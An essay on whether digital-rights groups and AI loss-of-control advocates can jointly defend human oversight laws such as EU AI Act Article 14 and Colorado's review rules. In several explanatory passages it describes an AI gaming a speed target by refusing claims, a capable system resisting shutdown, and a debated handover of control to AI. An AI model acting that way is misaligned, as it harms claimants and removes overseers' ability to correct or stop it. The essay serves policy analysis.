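# Can advocates focused on present AI harms and advocates worried about loss of control jointly defend human oversight laws?

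## What is a human oversight mandate, and who campaigns for one?

A human oversight mandate is a legal duty that a person supervise, review, override or be able to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The European Union and a few US states have such duties in law. Two groups support them for different reasons. Present-harms advocates work mainly on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair automated decisions. Loss-of-control advocates work mainly on the risk that humans lose the ability to direct or correct AI, suddenly or gradually. Both want a human in charge, so a joint defence of these laws looks natural. It also risks dilution, which happens when a group adopts a joint position that weakens or omits its specific demands.

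An agency that pays unemployment benefit might use AI to help decide claims. The system reads an application, checks it against other databases and recommends that a case handler refuse it. Officially, the case handler decides, but they may have a long queue of other files and no idea why the system recommended refusal.

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guidance page on the EU's AI Act, gives nearly the same example, in which a system works out whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and for how much, and passes a recommendation to a case handler. The Commission classes the system as high-risk, which under the Act means that it is used in a listed sensitive area or as a safety part of a regulated product. The oversight mandate therefore applies. The company that built the system (the "provider") must have designed it so that a person can oversee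 it. The agency (the "deployer") must assign oversight to someone competent who has the authority to override the recommendation, and it must tell applicants that it uses the system. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend it and alert the provider and the regulator.

No agency has to do any of this yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for product safety parts. The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package of amendments to the AI Act and other EU digital laws, pushed back the original dates.

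### The duties in EU law

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers can build the measures into the product, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

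The core of the article lists what the overseer must be able to do. In the benefits office, the case handler must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. For any given claim, the handler must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its recommendation. There must also be a "stop" button or similar way to halt the system in a safe state. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves plenty of room to argue about how much oversight one office needs.

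A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must each confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The list in Article 14 covers only what the case handler must be able to do. The article does not require them to open the file, so an office whose staff could override every refusal but never do may still be running a compliant system.

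Article 26 fills part of that gap. Its second paragraph, quoted in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so the agency cannot give the job to a temporary clerk who has no power to change the outcome. The next paragraph leaves the agency free to organise its own staff and resources, and the article sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload. Other paragraphs help overseers and investigators by requiring deployers to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, and by requiring public authorities to check that the system is in an EU database before they use it.

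Neither article gives the refused applicant a right to have a human look again. An older law, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), comes closer. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. As adopted, this right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still offer the person at least human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision. This is individual review, in which a person checks or reconsiders one automated decision about one affected person.

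The protection is less definite than it first appears when a benefits agency makes the decision. An agency would normally rely on a statute that authorises automated decisions. Article 22 requires that statute to contain "suitable measures" to protect the person, but does not specify them. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public only that such measures "may include" human intervention.

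The other difficulty is the word "solely". If a case handler signs every refusal, the agency can argue that a human decided. The EU's highest court has weakened that argument. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) summarises its ruling on SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA grants no loans itself, but the court held that its scoring counts as an automated decision in so far as the banks give the score "a determining role" in granting credit. By the same reasoning, an agency whose staff follow the recommendation almost every time would struggle to show that they made the decision. That extends the ruling, though, because the court has applied this reasoning to credit but not to welfare.

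### Human review in US state law

State laws in the US mostly regulate the decision and what the affected person can demand afterwards. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the most detailed definition. It covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about access to jobs, housing, education, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. A person who gets an adverse outcome must receive a plain-language account of the technology's role within thirty days. They can then ask to have wrong data corrected and for "meaningful human review".

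Under Colorado's definition of that phrase, the reviewer must be trained, must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer must also know enough about the system to understand its limits and the main factors behind its output, and must not "default to the system output". That last duty governs the reviewer's conduct, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires only awareness of automation bias on this point. But deployers owe the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), confirms that the act creates no new right for individuals to sue and that the attorney general enforces it.

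*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares Colorado's rules with California's. California's apply only where a business uses the technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. The business must then let people opt out in favour of another process, or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Tools that only assess ability for hiring or admission are exempt from that requirement if they work and do not unlawfully discriminate. To count as human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. This resembles Colorado's definition, but a California business whose reviewer meets the test is not covered by the rules at all, while in Colorado the review takes place after a refusal, at the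 person's request.

New York legislators wrote the rule that best fits the benefits agency. The New York State Senate's bill text barred state agencies from using automated decision-making to deliver public assistance without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2024 and signed amendments two months later, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reports. The state may since have repealed the law's accountability requirements, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

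### What the duties leave out

The EU's list of sensitive areas, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list covers benefits because claimants typically depend on the payments and are vulnerable in relation to the authority that makes them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*.

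Within each heading, small differences in what a tool does can decide whether it counts as high-risk. In the benefits office, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk in the European Commission's view, while one that looks up the claimant's age is exempt. A tool that summarises medical reports is also exempt, partly because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This reasoning is a little circular, because the oversight duty does not apply where the law presumes that a human is already paying attention.

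Jurisdictions also differ in which uses and organisations their rules cover. The Commission counts software that flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk, whereas Colorado's act excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. Colorado covers decisions on insurance claims, but the Commission treats the handling of health insurance claims as outside the high-risk list. California's rules bind only businesses above certain size or data-trading thresholds, so they don't cover public benefits agencies. It is unclear whether Colorado's act covers these agencies, because it includes public benefits as a covered field but defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which fits a contractor better than a government department.

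For loss-of-control advocates, the most important omission from Article 14 is general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The AI Act regulates these models separately in Chapter V, whose obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025). The obligations concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing "systemic risks". Developers may well adopt controls on a model to meet the systemic-risk duty, but Chapter V has no equivalent of Article 14's requirement for a named overseer who can override or stop the system. If a supplier builds the benefits tool on a general-purpose model, Article 14 covers the tool, but it doesn't cover the same model writing software or doing tasks online as an agent unless that use falls in a high-risk category.

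Colorado's exclusion is similar. The act doesn't cover a chatbot that gives people information or generates content, as long as nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use.

Each of these duties applies to a single system or decision, so an agency could comply with all of them while handing one function after another to AI. Detecting this would require aggregate oversight, which means supervising how much decision-making an organisation or society hands to AI, and in which functions. Of the measures described here, the AI Act's database of high-risk systems in public use comes closest, because an outsider could at least count the entries. Aggregate oversight matters most to people who worry about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their work and judgement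 step by step.

### The two groups of advocates

The present-harms side grew largely out of digital-rights and civil-rights work. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels-based network of organisations from across Europe, and Access Now does similar work internationally. Both have campaigned to ban some uses of AI outright, such as live facial recognition in public places, so human oversight is only one of their demands. In the US, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a long-standing coalition of civil-rights organisations. Two other groups mainly do research but also lobby. The AI Now Institute in New York studies the power of large technology companies. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, after leaving Google, to do AI research outside the industry's influence.

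The Washington-based Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) works closest to the statutes described above. Its AI programme covers police and government use, risk assessments, and the screening and scoring of individuals. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the new act gives people human review only in some cases, exempts many of the industries likely to use the technology, and leaves individuals unable to sue.

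The loss-of-control side is younger and smaller. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is best known for a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It also maintains one of the most widely used online editions of the AI Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies in Washington. In May 2023 its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode began as a student movement and now works on AI legislation in Congress and the states. These groups spend much of their effort on the companies that build the most capable models, which Article 14 and similar American laws mostly don't cover.

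Many groups that press for oversight laws belong to neither side, including consumer and child-safety organisations. In October 2026, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, joined EPIC in asking for stronger rules under Colorado's act and a companion law on chatbots. Unions support human oversight partly because it keeps people employed. The Manhattan Institute notes that in New York, the protections for public employees remained after the accountability requirements were gone, and now apply to most of the state's public employers.

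Some people and organisations also share the concerns of both main groups. Sneha Revanur started Encode in 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, which was clearly a present-harms cause. Politicians often hold both concerns. In late 2024, more than sixty state legislators from both parties signed an open letter, published by the IAPP, that listed unfairness and loss of control among the public's worries about AI. The legislators agreed that systems which make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure need human oversight. One of them was Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who later sponsored Senate Bill 26-189.

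## Why does each side want humans to oversee AI?

Present-harms advocates want a person involved in automated decisions so that someone who loses a benefit, job or loan can find out why and get mistakes corrected. Loss-of-control advocates want people to remain able to correct or stop AI systems, and some also want institutions to keep needing people. These aims diverge when an AI system works well, because better decisions remove much of what present-harms advocates object to but may speed up the gradual loss of human influence.

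### Decisions that people can contest

The case for human oversight based on present harms is older than today's AI. In *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 law review article, law professor Danielle Citron described US government software that cut off people's Medicaid and food stamps, instructed state agencies to pursue parents for child support, and removed voters from the rolls. She argued that the legal protections of the twentieth century were inadequate for such software.

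When an American agency decides one person's case, due process requires it to give that person notice and a chance to be heard. When it makes a rule that affects many people, it usually has to propose the rule publicly and take comments. Software that decides individual cases can also change the rules, because a programmer who turns a benefits rule into code can alter its meaning by accident. Citron reports that this happened in Colorado's benefits system. The altered rule then applies to every claimant, though the public never commented on it and a claimant at a hearing may not know that it exists.

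Extended to AI, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. When an institution refuses someone something important, that person is entitled to contest the refusal.
2. They can't contest it unless they know about it, get the real reasons, and reach someone who will listen and can change the outcome.
3. AI systems make mistakes and can discriminate, and the affected person usually can't tell from the result.
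4. Nobody can discipline a piece of software or vote it out of office, so some person has to answer for what it does.
5. The law should therefore guarantee a human who can examine the decision, explain it and change it.

Citron's examples show how people lose the chance to contest a decision. Some parents whom a system wrongly listed as owing child support lost in court by default because they never received notice. Systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody could retrace those steps. In a 2009 talk, also called *Technological Due Process*, Citron added that a person often cannot tell whether a defective algorithm, wrong facts or both produced the decision.

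A hearing doesn't necessarily fix this. Citron warned that hearing officers are prone to automation bias, and an expert who could show them the computer's mistake is expensive. To decide how much procedure an agency owes someone, US courts weigh the value of an extra safeguard against its cost, a test from the 1976 Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*. If an expert would charge $50,000 to analyze the benefits software and the claimant stands to gain $3,000, the claimant would probably not get the expert. But if the same fault has cost 1,000 people $3,000 each, $3 million is at stake, and a test applied to one hearing at a time accounts for that poorly. Citron therefore proposed a more inquisitorial approach, in which quality control of the whole system partly replaces hearings.

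Discrimination is also hard to detect from a single decision. A refusal letter can't show a claimant that the system refuses people from one ethnic group twice as often as others in the same circumstances. To find that pattern, someone needs access to the records of many decisions and has to compare them. Individual review is therefore a weak way to detect discrimination, although a run of similar complaints may prompt an investigation.

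Some advocates also appeal to dignity. They argue that an agency owes people an explanation and a hearing even when its decision was right, because those people are citizens with a stake in the outcome. This argument would hold no matter how far error rates fell. But it is easy to overstate, since a brief meeting with an overworked clerk may not feel very dignified, and many claimants would rather have a quick, correct answer.

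People who fight these cases usually care about more than the hearing. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm driven Decision making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), which covers decisions about disabled people, attributes a "devastating human toll" to tools that agencies adopt without effective notice, input, oversight and accountability. The demand for input is a demand to be consulted before an agency uses a tool.

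### Systems that people can correct and stop

Advocates worried about loss of control start from the technical problem that developers can't be sure what goal a system has learned. If an agency rewards its AI for closing files quickly, the AI may learn to refuse any claim that needs extra checks. Or it may learn a goal that matches what the agency wants during training but diverges from it once the claims change.

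*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the argument that researchers have built on problems like these. As AI systems become more capable, they will act more like agents, taking sequences of actions towards longer-term goals without human supervision. Some of those goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because gaining resources helps with almost any goal. A capable system might also try to stop people from switching it off, because being switched off would hinder almost any goal. People therefore need to be able to notice and correct a bad goal, or stop the system, before it has enough power to resist.

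Critics most often dispute the step from misbehaving software to an agent that resists control. A benefits tool that refuses too many claims has a badly chosen target, but it doesn't plan ahead and has nowhere to escape to. The argument applies better to general-purpose models working as agents, which is why the gap in Article 14 of the AI Act matters so much to advocates worried about loss of control.

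Oversight also gets harder as it becomes more important. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that if AI capabilities keep improving, direct human supervision will become impractical, and for some tasks impossible. Researchers in a field called scalable oversight are looking for ways for a weaker supervisor to check a stronger system. In one method, debate, a second AI challenges the first one's answer and a person judges how well the answer holds up. A law that only requires a competent overseer assumes that someone is capable of overseeing the system.

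The technical argument has little to do with due process, and the researchers behind the two bodies of work mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. In their account, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as one of justice. But they see an overlap on human oversight, because work on accountability and work on scalable oversight both try to make human supervision of complex systems reliable.

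### Institutions that depend on people

Some loss-of-control advocates think that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. The fullest version of this argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

1. Large systems such as the economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
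2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thought to function.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.
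5. The systems affect each other. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
6. If the systems drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently. At the extreme they could struggle to survive.

The argument about the state bears most directly on oversight laws. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and carry out the law. This gives people some leverage even where elections are weak, because a government can't antagonise its soldiers too much and officials use judgement when they apply a rule. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-run state to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. To impose a cruel rule on benefit claimants, a minister would currently need thousands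 of case handlers to go along with it, and some would leak it, interpret it generously or quit.

Few of these people would describe their jobs as a check on government power. That is part of the argument's appeal, but it also makes the argument hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the importance of this dependence is difficult to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

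"Gradual Disempowerment" gives oversight mandates only qualified support. Its proposals include legal requirements for human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy, taxes on AI revenue and ways to measure how much influence people have lost. But it expects measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may grow richer and more powerful than those that do. Oversight boards could also continue to exist formally while losing control of the systems they oversee, especially if reviewing one AI's work requires another AI.

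### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would notice and push back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it carried society along with it. Their scenario, he says, contains plenty of feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows a metaphor from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door and people still decide whether to go through.

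There is certainly some opposition. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from this year in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Oversight mandates are also an example of the resistance that Jedlička thinks the scenario leaves out. But people who object to a data centre and its effect on electricity bills may still be happy to let AI do their paperwork.

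Kulveit and colleagues answer the claim that people would notice by arguing that the pressures reinforce each other, so people would have to resist in politics while losing economic power, and perhaps while AI shapes what they read and believe. They also say that intervention is still possible, so their view isn't strictly deterministic. The disagreement is mostly about how strong the resistance would be and whether it would come in time. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, since it includes the possibility of major social conflict.

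Another objection is that governments can protect people from economic change, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who once funded the state through their taxes would then depend on it for their income, so the government would gain leverage over them just as they lost leverage over it.

The weakest part of the argument may be how much protection it attributes to people's work. Slave-owning societies depended heavily on enslaved people's labour and treated them appallingly. Many modern states support pensioners and severely disabled people who do little or no paid work, because the public thinks they should and because many of those people vote. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues accept that systems that relied on humans have done abhorrent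 things, and claim only that this reliance limited how bad they could get. This narrower claim is more plausible, but it leaves open how much protection would remain if people lost most of their jobs but kept their votes and legal rights.

### Harms that add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a view of existential risk between those of the two sides. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, she distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as an AI system seizing control. An accumulative one builds from less severe harms that weaken society until, as Kulveit and colleagues quote her, "a triggering event results in irreversible collapse".

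The harms in Jedlička's main scenario are manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security and to reliable knowledge, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. Several of these could appear on a digital-rights group's list of campaigns. On this account, wrongly refusing someone benefits harms that person and also, very slightly, makes people less willing to trust the government in an emergency.

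This differs from gradual disempowerment, which needs no collapse and could happen while public services improve. It also gives loss-of-control advocates their own reason to care about present harms. Present-harms advocates don't need that reason, and some may dislike it, because it makes an injustice to one person seem important mainly as a contribution to a larger problem. It is also uncertain whether unjust decisions would lead to collapse. Societies live with many of them for a long time without collapsing, and it is hard to say how many more would make the difference.

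### A benefits AI that works

Suppose a benefits agency replaces its case handlers with an AI that decides claims by itself. In tests, it makes fewer mistakes than the staff did and treats different groups more fairly. Everyone it refuses gets a clear letter with the real reasons, and can appeal to a trained human who reads the evidence, doesn't simply trust the system, and has the power to overturn its decision.

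Suppose the agency handles 100,000 claims a year. Staff used to wrongly refuse 4,000 of them, and the AI wrongly refuses 1,000. If one in four of the people wrongly refused appeals and wins, 3,000 a year were left without benefits when staff decided, compared with 750 now. Anyone who wants the case handlers back has to justify wrongly leaving 2,250 more people without benefits each year.

Present-harms advocates who care mainly about errors and discrimination should be fairly happy with the AI, since it gives them most of what they asked for. They would still want outside checks on the test results and continued monitoring, because an accurate system can become inaccurate within months if the law or the claimants change.

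Some due-process advocates would still object, because even a system that applies policy accurately can influence which policy the agency chooses. Citron cites a Massachusetts case in which technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. Modern AI handles vague standards better than 2008 software did, so this pressure may have eased, but it could return in another form if officials start to prefer rules whose results are easy to test.

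A related objection concerns the agency's right to decide at all. *The Automated Administrative State*, another law review article, points out that legislatures give agencies enormous power because agencies respond expertly and nimbly to changing conditions. It argues that scholars have mostly asked how automation can respect due process and have neglected whether an agency that automates is still legitimate. If the agency now relies on software it bought for its expertise, a good appeal process doesn't justify giving the agency that power.

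An appeal can help only those who file one, and in the example three-quarters of those wrongly refused never do. Advocates who value being heard for its own sake would also rather have a person consider the claim from the start than have a right to speak to someone after a refusal. Their objection is sincere, but I would find it hard to justify to the 2,250 people in the example.

Advocates who fear a sudden loss of control have little reason to worry about this system, because it does one job and the agency can turn it off. In practice, though, turning it off is only an option if the agency still has staff who can process claims by hand. Without them, nobody would get paid. Citron reports that Florida cut the workforce of its department for children and families by 43% after automating benefits, and that Texas expected to cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years. Human appeals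 could also get worse, because reviewers who have never decided an ordinary claim may struggle to recognise a bad decision.

Those who worry about gradual disempowerment would be the least satisfied, because the AI's good performance encourages the tax office, the immigration service and the police to adopt AI too. Each change might be sensible by itself, and only oversight of all the changes together would reveal their combined effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look good, with less low-level corruption and more efficient services, while citizens slowly lose the ability to influence how the state governs them.

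But they would struggle to use that argument against this office, because claimants benefit immediately, while one agency's contribution to disempowerment is tiny and speculative. A sensible advocate might let the AI decide benefit claims and insist on humans in the police and the army, where the ability to refuse an order matters more. The system looks even better on Kasirzadeh's account because it removes a source of injustice and distrust, although she would presumably worry about a cyberattack if every agency used the same system.

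### How the two sides compare

The loss-of-control side has two columns because people who fear a sudden loss of control and people who fear a gradual one want oversight for different reasons. Many advocates hold more than one of these views.

| | Present-harms advocates | Loss-of-control advocates: sudden loss | Loss-of-control advocates: gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of concern | A person or group that a decision affects | An AI system and the people who should be able to stop it | Institutions and society as a whole |
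| Who holds the claim | The affected person, who can demand reasons and a review | The public, usually through a regulator | Citizens collectively, including future ones |
| What counts as failure | A wrong, biased or unexplained decision with no remedy | A system that people can't correct or shut down | People keep their formal rights but barely influence what happens |
| Could the need for oversight end? | For some, if decisions became reliably accurate and fair; for those who value a hearing in itself, no | Possibly, if people could verify that AI was trustworthy | Probably not, since better AI makes handing over more tempting |
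| Trust in state power | Often low towards police and welfare agencies, higher towards courts | Often higher, because only a state could halt a powerful company's system | Mixed, because the state is both a protection and one of the things that could drift |

The last row could cause trouble in a coalition. A group that has spent years fighting police databases may not want to give the same government broad emergency powers over AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation and international coordination, but they share some of that unease. They warn that a state strong enough to protect people from economic or cultural change could become harder for those people to control.

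### Could the need for oversight end?

AI company leaders argued publicly about this in November 2026. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees at Anthropic, which makes Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Much as in the benefits example, they think that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters or curing disease, keeping humans in charge becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use instead of driving themselves once statistics show the cars are safer.

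The report quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." It also noted that he had said there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

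Other leaders rejected a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with" it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people should have agency over the future and, Castro reports, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk was gloomier, repeating his long-held view that humans will become like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrives.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He also said the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He argued that even a more efficient autocracy would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic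 chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). The criticism seems fair but limited. All these companies, including Anthropic, sell systems that take over more and more human work.

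Amodei's distinction is useful for cars and cancer drugs, but it is much less clear for government work. Deciding one benefit claim is a task, but an agency could hand over such tasks one by one until AI decided every benefit claim in the country with the authority of the state. That is a large part of governing, and AI would be doing it without anyone having decided that it should.

Not everyone who worries about AI safety wants to prevent a handover of control to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that people in AI safety circles "extraordinarily" commonly expect one, and that some think it would be good. Ball opposes a handover, and called the expectation of one the "silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture that OpenAI later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline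 Humans* (2026), he says that people in the industry share this view because a handover seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good. The writer Ruxandra Teslo heard a similar view in San Francisco. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying.

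Someone with that outlook could sincerely support human oversight laws while AI remains untrustworthy and want to repeal them once it becomes trustworthy. A due-process advocate who thinks people are owed a human hearing would still want to keep the laws, and so would anyone worried about gradual disempowerment.

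## Do warnings about losing control of AI draw attention from present harms?

Warnings that AI could wipe people out don't seem to make the public care less about the harms it already causes, according to the best experiment on the question. There is much less evidence on whether they divert funding and lawmakers' time, which campaigners depend on. Some present-harms advocates are convinced that the warnings do damage, and any coalition has to deal with this dispute, which became very public in spring 2023.

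### The 2023 letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange this quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems, watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. It asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It also mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but not discrimination.

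The first source in the letter's notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the biases and environmental costs of large language models. Its authors objected within days. In Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, the linguist Emily Bender complained that the letter misused their research, which was about existing models and their use within oppressive systems. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

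On 31 March, Bender and Mitchell published a joint reply with their co-authors Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major. The summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, hosted by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They considered the most pressing dangers to be worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands, as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

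The two groups' practical demands were closer than their tone suggested. The four authors agreed with several of the letter's proposals, including watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Both groups also objected to a few technology leaders making decisions for everyone else. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers, had supported the EU AI Act, and considered the challenges "not mutually exclusive".

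Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction. More than 350 people signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Critics became more suspicious because the signatories included the people building the technology. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* noted that Altman had recently suggested OpenAI might have to leave Europe because of the EU's planned rules, which dealt with present-day problems.

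### What the distraction argument claims

The critics make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that attention, money and political time are limited, so talk of extinction takes them away from people AI is already harming. Writing in Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna list wrongful arrests, surveillance, wage theft, and routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care as present harms. If a legislative committee has one month for AI and spends most of it on superintelligence, it has less time for people denied benefits by a faulty system.

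The other claim is that talk of extinction serves AI companies. An article in The Wire Science argues that a company gives up far less by warning about a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm its products cause now. The warning also makes the company look responsible. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* adds that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argues that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

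This second claim could be true even if the first is false. Public concern about bias might hold steady while executives gain influence over what governments do about it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the argument into four claims: that talking about existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They find little support for any of these. They argue that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco and energy companies did. They also think a company that deliberately raised fears about AI would probably bring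 more regulation on itself.

That last point is the weakest. A company can welcome rules for systems that don't exist yet while lobbying against rules for the ones it sells, and Altman's comments about Europe at least look like an example. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer. But Swoboda and colleagues are right that nobody has shown that extinction warnings cause the industry's influence, which its money and expertise would give it anyway.

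### The opposite complaint

Loss-of-control advocates complain in turn that focusing on today's uses of AI leaves more capable systems unregulated. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the Nature editorial, objects to critics who want to push existential risk aside or into the distant future. Its title refers to the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that if superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets one chance to respond correctly, so a law passed only after the harm appeared would come too late.

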